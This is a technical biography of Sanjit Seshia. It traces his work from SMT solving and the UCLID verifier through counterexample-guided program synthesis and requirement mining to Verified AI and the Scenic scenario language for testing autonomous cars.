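# Sanjit A. Seshia: career and work, from formal verification to verified AI

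## Student years to 2005: automated proof at Carnegie Mellon

Sanjit A. Seshia is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he holds the Cadence Founders Chair in electrical engineering and computer sciences. He works on formal methods, which use mathematics to specify, design and check computing systems. Since 2016 he has argued that there should be strong, ideally provable, assurance that AI-based systems meet mathematical requirements, a goal he calls Verified AI. The techniques behind Verified AI go back to the proof tools he helped to build as a doctoral student.

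### What a verifier takes in and returns

Formal verification means checking, by mathematical proof or systematic search, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs someone thought to try, it has to account for every possible run, even when there are infinitely many.

The verifier takes a mathematical description of the system (a circuit, a program, a protocol), an environment model and a specification. The environment model describes the conditions in which the engineer assumes the system will run, such as which instructions may reach a processor and what its memory may hold at the start. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. The verifier may run out of time, but if it finishes, it returns either "yes", meaning that every run the environment model allows satisfies the specification, or a counterexample,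 which is a run that violates it. A "yes" covers only what the engineer wrote down, so the proof doesn't account for anything in the world that the environment model omits.

Many verifiers turn this question into a formula. They write the system and its environment as constraints, add the negation of the specification, and check whether all of these can be satisfied together. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the specification holds.

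So a solver does the work. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true. Given "(a or b) and (not a or b)", it finds a solution with b true. If "and not b" is added, it finds that there is no solution. Hardware and software designs also involve integers, arrays and functions, and satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends SAT to formulas that include them. The "theory" fixes what the symbols mean. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a handbook survey by Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, including Seshia, gives the example "x < y and not (x < y + 0)". Some unusual interpretation of "+" and "0" would make that formula true. An engineer who means ordinary integers needs the answer "no solution", and an SMT solver gives it.

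### Bombay and Pittsburgh

Seshia received his B.Tech. in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, in 1998. In IIT Bombay's alumni profile, *Prof. Sanjit Arunkumar Seshia*, he says he developed "research interests spanning both formal methods and artificial intelligence" there. He wrote this long afterwards, when he was already known for combining the two fields, so it is weak evidence that he had any such plan in 1998. His graduate work was in formal methods.

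He moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and received a master's degree in 2000 and a doctorate in 2005. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Sanjit Arunkumar Seshia lists his adviser as Randal Bryant and his dissertation as *Adaptive Eager Boolean Encoding for Arithmetic Reasoning in Verification*.

### UCLID

Seshia built the verifier UCLID with Bryant and Shuvendu Lahiri, who was then also at Carnegie Mellon and later at Microsoft Research. Bryant, Lahiri and Seshia (2002) describe its logic in *Modeling and Verifying Systems Using a Logic of Counter Arithmetic*. The logic allows comparing integers and adding constants, as in x < y + 3, but not adding or multiplying variables in general. To compensate, it includes two devices for describing large systems.

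The first is the uninterpreted function, about which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Suppose an engineer wants to show that these three statements conflict: a·(f(b) + f(c)) = d, b·(f(a) + f(c)) ≠ d, and a = b. Replacing "+" and "·" with unknown functions g and h preserves the conflict, because a = b still makes the two left-hand sides identical. Engineers can likewise check a processor's control logic without modelling how its adder works. But the solver can no longer use facts such as a·b = b·a, and if the design relies on one of them, the tool may report a counterexample that no real multiplier would produce.

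UCLID's other device is the lambda expression, which defines a function by a formula. The tool treats a memory M as a function from addresses to values. Writing the value D at address A produces a new function, which returns D if the address is A and otherwise returns whatever M returned. This works for a memory of any size. Bryant and colleagues could therefore model systems with infinitely many states, including unbounded memories, queues that lose messages and networks of identical processes. They applied their methods to an out-of-order execution unit (which runs instructions as their inputs become ready) and to the load-store unit of an industrial microprocessor.

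When a claim was false, UCLID could give the user a concrete counterexample. *The UCLID Decision Procedure*, by Lahiri and Seshia, describes an operation on a memory m that replaces every entry smaller than a + 1 with a. The claim to be checked is that if f(m(b)) = f(m(a)), the operation leaves the entry at address b unchanged. UCLID refuted this with a = 23, b = 32, m(23) = 18, m(32) = 22 and f(18) = f(22) = 3. The entry at address 32 is 22, which is less than 24, so the operation changes it to 23. Lahiri and Seshia report that such counterexamples were extremely useful for debugging.

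To reach an answer UCLID translated the formula, in stages, into one that a SAT solver could take:

1. It expanded the lambda expressions, substituting the actual arguments. In the worst case this makes the formula exponentially larger, though Barrett and colleagues note that memory operations rarely cause it, since the old memory appears in only one branch of each write.
2. It replaced function applications by fresh variables. If f(a₁) becomes v₁, then f(a₂) becomes "v₁ if a₂ = a₁, otherwise v₂", which keeps the promise that equal inputs give equal outputs.
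3. It turned the remaining formula, which now spoke only of integers, into true/false variables.

The last stage is where the thesis comes in. There are two quite different ways to do it.

### One contradiction, encoded twice

No three integers x, y and z can satisfy x < y, y < z and z < x, because the constraints form a cycle. A SAT solver, however, accepts only true/false variables.

*Small-domain encoding* gives each integer a few bits. These demands concern only the order of the three values, never the distance between them. If any integers at all satisfied them, one could replace the smallest by 0, the next by 1 and the largest by 2, and the demands would still hold. So it is enough to search the values 0 to 2, and two bits per variable will do. Write x₁ for the high bit of x and x₀ for the low bit. Then x < y becomes

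(¬x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ ((x₁ ↔ y₁) ∧ ¬x₀ ∧ y₀)

or, in words: either y has a 1 in the high place where x has a 0, or the high bits agree and the same is true of the low place. The other two comparisons look alike, and the solver gets six Boolean variables in all.

Why does no assignment work? If x₁ is 1, the formula for x < y forces y₁ to be 1, which forces z₁ to be 1, which forces x₁ to be 1. Hence the three high bits are equal, and the low bits have to settle everything. But x < y now requires y₀ = 1, and y < z requires y₀ = 0. (Two bits can also spell the number 3. That does no harm, since the argument covers it.)

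*Direct encoding* replaces each comparison with a Boolean variable, with p for x < y, q for y < z, and r for z < x. The formula becomes p ∧ q ∧ r, which is satisfiable because nothing yet relates the three variables. The translator has to add the transitivity rule p ∧ q → ¬r, since x < y and y < z imply x < z, which makes z < x false. The solver then derives ¬r from p and q, which contradicts r.

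Three variables and one rule look better than six variables and a page of bit logic, and on this example they are. What happens on large formulas is less obvious. Barrett and colleagues give worst-case figures for both methods:

| Comparisons in the formula | Small-domain: bound on the values to search | Direct: worst-case size of the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities, x = y | n | cubic |
| Differences, x − y ≤ c | n·(b + 1) | exponential |
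| Any linear constraint | (n + 2)·min(n + 1, m)·(b + 1)·(w·a)ᵏ | doubly exponential |

In the table, n is the number of variables, m the number of constraints, b the largest constant and a the largest coefficient. The number of constraints that are not simple differences is k, and w is the largest number of variables in any one of them. In the example above, the general rule for differences would have allowed values up to 6, since n is 3 and a strict "less than" is a difference of at least 1. Examining the particular formula gave the smaller range of 0 to 2, and such tightening matters a good deal in practice.

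As the table shows, small-domain encoding needs a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the bound, while direct encoding can need a very large number of transitivity rules. Even so, large sets of these rules often solve quickly, because most are Horn clauses or can become Horn clauses after renaming. A Horn clause has at most one un-negated variable, and a solver can work through such clauses by simple forward deduction. Direct encoding is therefore faster when the formula generates a manageable number of transitivity rules, and small-domain encoding is faster when there would be too many rules but the values stay in a narrow range.

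In *A hybrid SAT-based decision procedure for separation logic with uninterpreted functions* (2003), Seshia, Lahiri and Bryant tested both encodings on a varied set of hardware and software benchmarks and concluded that neither was robust to changes in the kind of formula. They therefore combined the two. The translator puts variables in separate classes when no comparison links them, directly or through other variables, and it can encode each class differently. It chooses the encoding using a rule that a machine-learning program derived from earlier formulas, based on measurable features of the current formula. This is what "adaptive" means in the thesis title, and the main result is that the adaptive method is more robust across different kinds of formula than either encoding alone. Barrett and colleagues, including Seshia, call it the first successful use of machine learning to select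 an algorithm inside an SMT solver.

Both encodings preserve the answer exactly, so a bad choice by the learned rule wastes time but never produces a proof of a false statement.

### Eager and lazy

"Eager" in the title means that the solver translates every fact about integers that the SAT solver could need before the search starts, whereas a lazy solver lets the SAT solver propose a solution first and corrects it afterwards.

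On the same example, a lazy solver passes "p and q and r" to the SAT solver with no rules attached. The SAT solver sets all three to true. A separate theory solver, which handles only lists of arithmetic facts, then checks x < y, y < z, z < x and finds the cycle. The lazy solver adds the clause "not all of p, q and r" and searches again, but finds no solution. That clause is logically the same as the transitivity rule, which the eager translator included before the search began.

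Which is better depends on how many such corrections the search requires, and Seshia and Bryant (2005) offer a clear measurement in *Deciding Quantifier-Free Presburger Formulas Using Parameterized Solution Bounds*. They wanted to extend UCLID to general linear constraints, but the standard bound was impractical because the number of bits per variable grew faster than the number of constraints, and real formulas have hundreds or thousands of constraints. So they looked at formulas from four software-verification projects. In every formula, over 97% of the constraints were simple differences, and the rest involved at most six variables each. They used this to derive the bound in the table's last row, where the number of bits per variable grows with k, the number of constraints that aren't simple differences, and hardly at all with the total number of constraints.

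They then timed UCLID against two lazy provers, ICS and CVC-Lite, with a limit of one hour per formula. On ten formulas from a project that searched for security flaws, UCLID never took more than four seconds, while ICS failed to finish three and CVC-Lite failed to finish two. One unsatisfiable formula took UCLID 1.1 seconds and ICS 670, because ICS had to reject 25,776 inconsistent guesses one by one. But on three formulas from Blast, a checker that had been run on device drivers, ICS answered in a twentieth of a second or less, while UCLID needed up to 17 seconds, nearly all of it spent on translation. The contradictions in these formulas were shallow, so a lazy solver found them almost at once. Thirteen formulas is a small sample, and the comparison tests particular programs as much as it tests the two approaches. Still, it makes sense that eager translation would help when a formula's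 logical structure is complicated and waste time when a lazy solver needs only a guess or two.

The field mostly adopted the lazy approach instead. Barrett and colleagues list a dozen lazy solvers, including Z3 and Yices, and name UCLID as the main eager one. In the lazy approach, a theory solver can use whatever algorithm and data structure suit its theory, and it needs to handle only plain lists of facts, which makes it easier to write and improve. Eager translation remained popular for arithmetic over fixed-width numbers, which are already represented as bits. Jha, Limaye and Seshia describe a later solver of this kind, *Beaver*.

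### From processors to worms

In 2005 Seshia and Bryant worked with a group at the University of Wisconsin to apply these tools to computer security. Commercial virus scanners looked for known sequences of instructions, and virus writers evaded them by renaming registers, shuffling code or inserting instructions that do nothing. In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues looked for behaviour instead. They wrote templates for behaviour such as a loop that decrypts data into memory and then jumps to it, using variables in place of specific registers and addresses. They then searched suspicious programs for code that matched a template.

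If the template uses one value in two places, the detector must prove that the program's corresponding expressions are equal, despite any junk instructions the attacker has put in between. For example, if the program computes ecx = eax + 1 and later uses ecx − 1, the detector must check whether that is still the old value of eax. The group used four checkers, ordered from least to most computation: a list of known sequences that do nothing, random execution, a theorem prover called Simplify, and UCLID. UCLID was the most precise because, unlike Simplify, it could reason about machine arithmetic on bits.

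The decryption template matched all 21 worm samples, seven each from the Netsky, Beagle and Sober families, and the detector raised no false alarms on the benign programs the group tried. It took between 56 and 100 seconds per worm on average, which is slow for a scanner. The proofs made its matches trustworthy, but a program that didn't match was not necessarily safe. The group also proved that no algorithm can solve the general problem, and their own detector missed programs that did the same job but wrote to memory in a different order. It would also fail to match a doubling in the template with a bit shift in the program.

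### The CAV Award

Seshia's dissertation won the Distinguished Dissertation Award of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, according to PLDI's 2016 conference biography, *Sanjit Seshia*. In 2021, the annual conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV) gave its award to 21 researchers for "pioneering contributions to the foundations of the theory and practice" of SMT. They included Bryant, Lahiri, Seshia and Ofer Strichman, who had worked with Bryant and Seshia on direct encoding in 2002.

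The award committee describes how, around 2002, SAT solvers had suddenly become much faster and several groups independently had the idea of making one the main driver of search in a richer logic. The committee does not single out UCLID or favor eager solvers over lazy ones, and the Carnegie Mellon group shares the prize with builders of lazy solvers such as Clark Barrett and Leonardo de Moura.

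## Berkeley from 2005: program synthesis, embedded systems and a textbook

Seshia joined the Berkeley faculty in 2005. The tools he had helped build at Carnegie Mellon used solvers to search a finished design for a run that broke its specification. At Berkeley he began using the same kind of solver to produce designs. In program synthesis, the engineer supplies a specification and a model of the environment, and a program must find a system that satisfies the specification in that environment.

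Synthesis is usually harder than checking. Seshia's *Sciduction* (2012) gives an example from circuit design. Deciding whether two combinational circuits compute the same function is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, yet chip companies do it routinely. Building a circuit from a finite stock of components is Σ₂-complete, which most theorists believe is harder still, and when he wrote, engineers could do it only in very limited settings.

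He also points out that verification already involves a good deal of synthesis. Proving that a system never reaches a bad state often requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Finding an invariant for a solver to check is a synthesis problem.

### A proposer and a verifier

In 2006 Armando Solar-Lezama, Tancau, Rastislav Bodik, Seshia and colleagues published *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. Solar-Lezama and Bodik were then at Berkeley. In the paper's method, the programmer writes a slow, obvious version of a program as the specification, then a "sketch" of a fast version, with "??" marking holes where the details are hard to get right.

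One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a word, so that 1010 0111 gives 0000 1000. A programmer who half remembers the trick can write

~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

where ~ flips every bit and & keeps the bits that are 1 on both sides. The compiler fills the holes with 0 and 1, which gives ~x & (x + 1).

An earlier sketching system, StreamBit, derived programs by rewriting the specification with domain-specific rules. Only one of its developers could write non-trivial sketches for it. The new compiler needed no such rules, because it searched all the ways to fill a sketch's holes and used a verifier to reject the wrong ones.

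If c stands for all the unknown bits in the holes, P for the specification and S for the sketch, the compiler has to solve

∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

A SAT solver can look for a c or for an x, but it has no direct way to handle "there is a c that works for every x". So the group used two SAT solvers in a loop:

1. The proposer looks for a c that makes the sketch agree with the specification on the inputs collected so far. If there is none, the sketch has no correct completion.
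2. The verifier looks for any input on which the completed program and the specification differ. If there is none, the program is correct.
3. Otherwise the loop adds that input to the collection and starts again.

This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. "Inductive" means that the proposer generalizes from examples.

Take a small case. The sketch is "x AND m", the specification is x mod 4, and x and m are both four-bit numbers. (The real compiler starts with one random input. Here the proposer starts with none and always picks the smallest mask that fits.)

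| Proposed m | Counterexample | Masks that fit the counterexamples so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary 0000) | x = 1 gives 0, should be 1 | the eight odd masks |
| 1 (binary 0001) | x = 2 gives 0, should be 2 | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| 3 (binary 0011) | none | |

The masks 7, 11 and 15 also fit both counterexamples but are wrong, so the two examples don't establish that 3 is right. The verifier's last check establishes it by covering all sixteen inputs. If the proposer had tried 7, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 4. Each counterexample determines at least one bit of m that the earlier ones left open, so at most four are needed, in any order.

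Solar-Lezama and colleagues saw the same pattern in their benchmarks. The number of rounds grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits, although in theory the loop might have to go through every input before it stops. One error-detection routine with 8,192 unknown bits took 511 rounds, even though it had over four billion possible 32-bit inputs.

Their largest test was AES, the standard cipher. The fast version replaces most of the arithmetic with lookup tables, and the sketch left those tables blank, leaving 32,768 bits unknown. Each input helped fill only a few entries, so the loop ran 655 times, taking about 13 minutes in total to propose candidates and 66 to verify them. The finished code was within 10% of the speed of OpenSSL's hand-tuned version and roughly a thousand times faster than the specification it came from.

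Small puzzles could also be slow to solve. A sketch that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word took 1,594 seconds when the programmer left the masks, the shifts and the number of steps open. The time fell to 22 seconds when the programmer specified that the first shift was 1 and each later shift was a multiple of the one before. Such hints about the form of the answer probably helped far more than a faster solver would have, and Seshia built much of his later theory around them.

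### Synthesis without a specification

The sketching compiler needs a specification that a verifier can check. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010), Susmit Jha, Sumit Gulwani, Seshia and Ashish Tiwari dealt with cases where there isn't a usable one. One of their applications was malware, which Seshia had already worked on in 2005. An analyst has deliberately tangled code and wants a short program that does the same thing. The tangled code is the only description of the task, and it may contain constructs meant to defeat solvers.

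So they treated the tangled code as an oracle, a box that takes an input and returns an output. The analyst supplies a library of components, such as shifts, additions and bitwise operations. An SMT solver finds a loop-free program made from those components that matches every input-output pair seen so far. It then looks for a second program that also matches those pairs but gives a different output on some new input. The synthesizer runs the tangled code on that input, and the result rules out at least one of the two programs. The search stops when the solver can't find a second program.

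After the inputs x = 1 and x = 2, the masks 3 and 7 are both still possible. They give different outputs for x = 4. The oracle returns 0 for that input, which eliminates 7 and 15. The input x = 8 then eliminates 11.

Seshia gives a real example, a routine full of flags and nested conditions inside an endless loop. In less than half a second, the synthesizer reduced it to four lines that multiply y by 45. They shift y left by two and add y to get 5y, then shift 5y left by three and add 5y to get 45y. The number of queries the synthesizer needs depends on what the program computes and hardly at all on how thoroughly someone has disguised it, which is a large advantage against an opponent who can easily add more disguise. The International Conference on Software Engineering gave the paper its Most Influential Paper award in 2020.

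### Syntax-guided synthesis

By 2013 many synthesizers used these ideas, but each had its own input language, which made them hard to compare. SMT solvers had improved quickly once their builders shared a file format and an annual competition. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik, Seshia, Solar-Lezama and six others, proposed a standard problem and format that could bring similar progress to synthesis.

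The problem has four parts: a background theory T, such as integer arithmetic; an unknown function f; a formula φ that constrains f; and a grammar that generates a set L of allowed expressions. The task is to find an expression e in L such that φ is valid in T when e replaces f.

The grammar can decide whether there is an answer at all. Suppose φ is

f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x

and the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants. Every such expression has the form ax + by + c. Symmetry forces a = b, so f(x, y) = a(x + y) + c. Now put y = −x. The second condition becomes c ≥ x for every integer x, which is impossible. If the grammar allows "if … then … else" with comparisons, one answer is "if x ≥ y then x else y", the larger of the two.

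Engineers can also use the grammar to improve performance. They might ask for a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with only seven multiplications, which constrains how the expression is written without changing what it computes. Alur and colleagues tried three methods for the proposer: listing expressions in order of size, using an SMT solver to find one that fits, and making random edits. All three used the same loop with a verifier.

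### What the structural assumption guarantees

Holes, component libraries and grammars all restrict the proposer's search. Seshia calls the general method sciduction, short for "structure-constrained induction and deduction". It combines an algorithm that learns from examples, a solver that answers logical questions along the way, and a structure hypothesis, which is an assumption about the form of the solution.

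The restriction is necessary because a learner that assumes nothing about the answer has no reason to prefer any guess about inputs it hasn't seen. It can only memorize. But the assumption may be false, and Seshia makes the guarantee depend on it. Let C be the class of all possible answers, H the restricted class and Ψ the specification. The structure hypothesis is valid if

(some c in C satisfies Ψ) ⟹ (some c in H satisfies Ψ)

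Under the hypothesis, if the problem has an answer, it has one of the assumed form. A sciductive procedure must be sound whenever the hypothesis is true, meaning that any answer it returns is correct, or in some applications correct with high probability. Seshia makes no guarantee if the hypothesis is false.

He describes two ways oracle-guided synthesis can fail, and the masks can illustrate both. Suppose the library contains only masks, but the hidden program computes x mod 3. It turns 4 into 1, which no mask can do, so the synthesizer reports that there is no solution, which is a harmless failure. Now suppose the hidden program, much like malware with a secret trigger, computes x mod 4 except when x is 13, where it returns 0. The inputs 1, 2, 4 and 8 leave only the mask 3, so the search stops and returns 3, which is wrong on 13.

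A verifier that checks the candidate against a full specification prevents the second failure. It would return x = 13, the proposer would find no mask that fits, and the loop would end without an answer. Without such a verifier, a bad assumption about structure can produce a wrong program that looks finished.

Sometimes the engineer can prove the hypothesis. One of Seshia's examples is an automatic gearbox whose controller decides when to change gear. He assumes that the safe switching conditions are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit on each variable. An engineer can prove this if each variable only rises or only falls within each gear and the controller records the variables with finite precision. Even then, the result depends on a numerical simulator that always classifies states correctly.

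His timing tool, GameTime, relies on assumptions that are harder to check. How long a program takes depends on the processor and its caches, and building a model of even a simple microcontroller can take months. GameTime instead measures the program on the real hardware. Its guarantee requires that each stretch of code take a fixed time plus a disturbance whose average along any path is bounded, and that the slowest path be slowest by a clear margin. Under those conditions, given enough tests, its answer about the worst case is correct with whatever probability below 1 the user chooses.

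In one experiment the program had 256 paths, one for each value of an 8-bit exponent. GameTime measured nine of them and correctly predicted the distribution of times for all 256. Nine are enough if the time each bit adds doesn't depend on the other bits, since the times of the remaining paths can then be calculated from one baseline path and one variation for each bit. The result is impressive, but it comes from one program on a simulated processor, and the program suits that assumption well.

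In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) asked when such loops stop. If the class of candidate programs is finite, CEGIS always terminates. If it is infinite, the loop may run forever, and what it can learn depends on the counterexamples it gets. They proved that a learner with unlimited memory can synthesize exactly the same programs from arbitrary counterexamples as from minimal ones, but that restricting counterexamples to the size of the positive examples already seen makes it strictly weaker. When memory is limited, the same restriction lets the learner synthesize some programs it otherwise couldn't, a result they call contrary to intuition.

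For finite classes, they related speed to the teaching dimension, the number of examples a perfect teacher needs to identify any member of the class. The teaching dimension of the four-bit masks is one, because 15 AND m equals m. A CEGIS loop that has to handle an arbitrary program from a class needs at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension, and it may need more because the verifier returns any input on which the current candidate fails.

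Jha and Seshia also explain how formal synthesis differs from ordinary machine learning. In machine learning, the data may be noisy, a few errors are acceptable, and the learner usually takes its examples from a fixed collection. In formal synthesis, the answer must meet a specification exactly, and designing the oracle is part of the task.

### Mining requirements from car controllers

Engineers who build engine controllers often have only vague requirements, such as "better fuel-efficiency", and no precise specification to give a verifier. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) used the synthesis loop to work out a specification from the system itself. Xiaoqing Jin was at UC Riverside, Alexandre Donzé and Seshia at Berkeley, and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh at the Toyota Technical Center. Toyota funded part of the Berkeley work.

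The engineer writes a template with blanks, such as "speed always stays below π₁ and engine speed always stays below π₂". The proposer finds the tightest values that hold in every simulation so far. A second program then searches for inputs, such as patterns of throttle and brake, that make the system violate the resulting requirement. If it finds a violation, that run is added to the collection and the proposer loosens the values. The loop stops when the search finds no violation.

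The program searches for violations by adjusting the inputs to lower a score. For "speed never exceeds 120 mph", a run's score is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed during that run. A run with a score of 2 narrowly satisfies the requirement, and a run with a negative score violates it. The proposer can use binary search when a template is monotonic, meaning that raising the value in a blank can only make the requirement easier to satisfy, or only harder. The group used an SMT solver to prove monotonicity where it could.

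This second program is a falsifier. It is weaker than the verifier in the sketching compiler because it relies on simulations, which can miss violations. No algorithm can determine in general whether a system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching has a violation. The group reports that tools that do give proofs hadn't scaled to the controllers they wanted to study.

Their first test was a model of a four-speed automatic transmission. They mined the requirements that the car stays below 155 mph and the engine below 4,858 rpm, and that the car can't reach 100 mph in 12.2 seconds. They also looked for the shortest time the gearbox could spend in second gear. Using the falsifier S-TaLiRo, they got a minimum of 1.79 seconds after a search of more than five hours. Using the falsifier in Donzé's tool Breach, they found a run in which the gearbox left second gear after about a tenth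 of a second, so the 1.79-second requirement was false. The group warns that this wasn't a fair comparison of the tools, since it had tuned Breach's inputs for the problem, but the result also shows that whether a mined requirement is correct can depend on such tuning.

The second test was an industrial model of the air supply to a diesel engine, with more than 4,000 blocks. To find the highest pressure after a sudden change in fuel, the loop ran for 13 hours and 7,000 simulations. The falsifier refuted seven candidates, and the loop stopped at the eighth. Then the group asked how quickly the pressure settled. After four rounds, the mined settling time had moved almost to the end of the simulation, and the error was still too large. The pressure was oscillating, which the designers confirmed was a real bug, and the group traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table.

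I would not be comfortable calling the 13-hour result a verified limit, and the group doesn't call it one.

 The bug is stronger evidence, because anyone can rerun the simulation and see the oscillation.

### The textbook with Edward Lee

Cars and gearboxes are cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical processes. Seshia wrote a textbook on them, *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, with Edward Lee, a former chair of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department. According to the book, Lee's research is on the design, modelling and simulation of embedded real-time systems.

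They argue that people never notice most computers, such as those that run a car's brakes and airbags or control robots in a factory, and that the main difficulties in designing them come from their interaction with the physical world. A brake controller that computes the right answer too late has failed, even if its program is correct by the usual standards of software. They therefore teach readers to model physical motion as well as to design and analyse programs. Readers need some background in programming, algorithms and discrete mathematics, and in signals and systems, which electrical engineers study.

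The first edition appeared in 2011 as a free electronic book with printing on demand. The second edition, with two new chapters, came out in the same way (Lee and Seshia, 2015) and then from MIT Press (Lee and Seshia, 2017). Lee and Seshia wrote the book for advanced undergraduates, beginning graduate students and practising engineers. China Machine Press published a translation of the first edition, and Lee and Seshia wrote a companion lab book with Jeff Jensen. There was also an online course with automatic grading.

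### Honours

Seshia received a Sloan Research Fellowship and the US government's Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE). He also received the Frederick Emmons Terman Award for his contributions to teaching in electrical engineering and computer science. He became a Fellow of the IEEE in the class of 2018 and of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in the class of 2020. The IEEE and ACM citations both mention synthesis and verification but not AI, although he had been writing about Verified AI since 2016.

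## Verified AI, 2016 to 2023

Seshia wrote the first version of his paper on Verified AI for a workshop on AI safety and control that Carnegie Mellon held in June 2016. His co-authors were Shankar Sastry of Berkeley and Dorsa Sadigh, who was at Stanford by the time they revised it in October 2017. *Communications of the ACM* published an expanded version in July 2022, and Seshia discusses it in the magazine's video *Toward Verified AI*.

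In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe five challenges to verifying AI systems and offer a principle for addressing each. A verifier needs a system model, an environment model and a specification. Engineers can write these for a device driver, but Seshia and his coauthors argue that none of the three is easy to write for a self-driving car. They add that engineers also lack solvers that could handle such a problem and a method for building the car's software correctly in the first place.

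They use "formal verification" loosely enough to include falsifiers, and most of the tools that followed work this way.

### The challenges and the proposed answers

Formal verification usually handles an uncertain environment by assuming it can do anything within broad limits. A system that is safe under that assumption is also safe in the real environment, whose behavior is more limited. This approach doesn't work in rush-hour traffic. If the other cars may do anything a car can do, one of them can always swerve into the car under test, and the verifier keeps finding crashes that no engineer could prevent.

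Seshia and colleagues propose working backwards from the system. Given a system S and a specification Φ, the designers look for an assumption A about the environment such that S satisfies Φ whenever A holds. For a braking system, A might be that the road has enough grip for hard braking. The car then monitors whether A holds as it drives. Ideally A is the weakest assumption that works, but the designers may have to settle for a stronger one that the sensors can check and, if necessary, a human driver can understand. The group had managed this only in simple cases. They also want to learn environment models from data, as Sadigh and others had done by recording people in driving simulators.

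The system is hard to model because part of it is learned. A neural network has many parameters, and it may change as new data arrive. Seshia and his coauthors propose replacing it, for the analysis, with a simpler model that tracks uncertainty. If the data suggest that a driver yields with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the verifier should check the whole range, not just 0.8. It would also help if the learner produced explanations of its predictions that the verifier could use.

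SAT and SMT solvers give yes-or-no answers. Engineers working on a learning system also want numbers, such as how close a car came to a collision, and large sets of realistic test data. The paper proposes a class of randomized and quantitative methods to meet these needs. One of them, control improvisation, generates random examples under a hard constraint, a soft constraint and a randomness requirement. For road scenes, the hard constraint might be that no two cars overlap, the soft constraint that nine scenes in ten have traffic on the right-hand side, and the randomness requirement that no single scene comes up too often.

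To build systems that are correct from the start, Seshia and his coauthors use the synthesis loop from his earlier work, often with a falsifier to search for counterexamples. They doubt this will be enough for autonomous driving, so they also recommend a verified backup that can take over while the car is running.

### Specifying the car instead of the detector

That leaves the specification. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define, in terms of pixels, every image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that. Seshia and his colleagues instead specify how the car should behave. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state and doesn't refer to the neural network.

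Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s². It stops in

v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 m

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and its detector misses a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead. The car has 35 m, or 1.75 seconds, before it must brake. If the detector finds the obstacle in that time, the miss does no harm. If it first finds the obstacle at 20 m, the car hits it at √(400 − 2·8·20), or about 9 m/s. An accuracy score for the detector would count a miss at 60 m and a miss at 22 m the same.

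Whether a miss matters also depends on factors outside the detector, such as the car's speed and the road surface. At 30 m/s the stopping distance is 56 m, so a miss at 60 m leaves about an eighth of a second to start braking. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop even from 20 m/s.

A tester can use this to narrow the search, for example by simulating the car once with a detector that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If the car is safe both times, the detector's errors probably don't matter in that situation. If it crashes both times, the fault lies elsewhere. The tester then looks for images that fool the network, but only in situations where the two results differ. This is a heuristic, since a detector that switches between right and wrong could conceivably do worse than one that is always wrong.

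The minimum-distance rule is easy to write partly because it leaves so much out. A parked car satisfies it, and so does a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, although the driver behind may not stop in time. Engineers can add requirements about progress and smooth braking, but then they have to trade the requirements off against each other, which makes the specification hard to write again. Seshia and colleagues claim only that specifying the whole system is easier "in many if not most cases".

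For some systems, this approach doesn't help at all. A chatbot consists mostly of its learned component, and "gives a good answer" is no easier to define for the product than for the model inside it. The paper suggests mining likely specifications from observed behaviour, but a mined specification describes what a system does, including its bugs. Ramamoorthy, Ringert and colleagues (2024) looked at autonomous systems in a range of domains and found that the main difficulties of specifying trustworthiness are shared across domains, and that uncertainty about the surroundings makes these difficulties worse. The approach works best for cars, aircraft and robots, where an engineer can measure at least some of the harm as a physical distance.

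### Scenic

To search for failures of the whole car, a tester needs a large supply of realistic situations. If a program places twelve cars at random, some will face sideways and some will overlap. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a language for describing better ones. Daniel Fremont and Tommaso Dreossi, both then at Berkeley, designed it with Seshia and others. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and a simulator turns each sampled scene into images. A short program might look like this:

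```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (-4, 4) @ (10, 40),
    facing (-8, 8) deg relative to roadDirection
require[0.8] (distance to other) < 25
```

The first line puts the car with the camera at a random point on the road. The next two put a second car 10 to 40 m ahead and up to 4 m to either side, pointing within 8 degrees of the direction of traffic. The last line is a soft constraint that Scenic enforces with probability 0.8, so at least 80% of the scenes will have the cars less than 25 m apart. By default, Scenic also rejects any scene in which objects overlap, leave the map or are out of the camera's view. It samples scenes until one meets every requirement, which took at most several hundred tries for the reasonable programs the group tested.

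Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to improve a network that detects cars, with the video game Grand Theft Auto V as the simulator. They took 5,000 training images from an existing synthetic collection and replaced 250 of them with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another. On a test set of such images, precision (the share of detections that are correct) rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and performance on the original test set stayed the same. The baseline varied by about 6 points between training runs, so the gain is not large compared with that variation.

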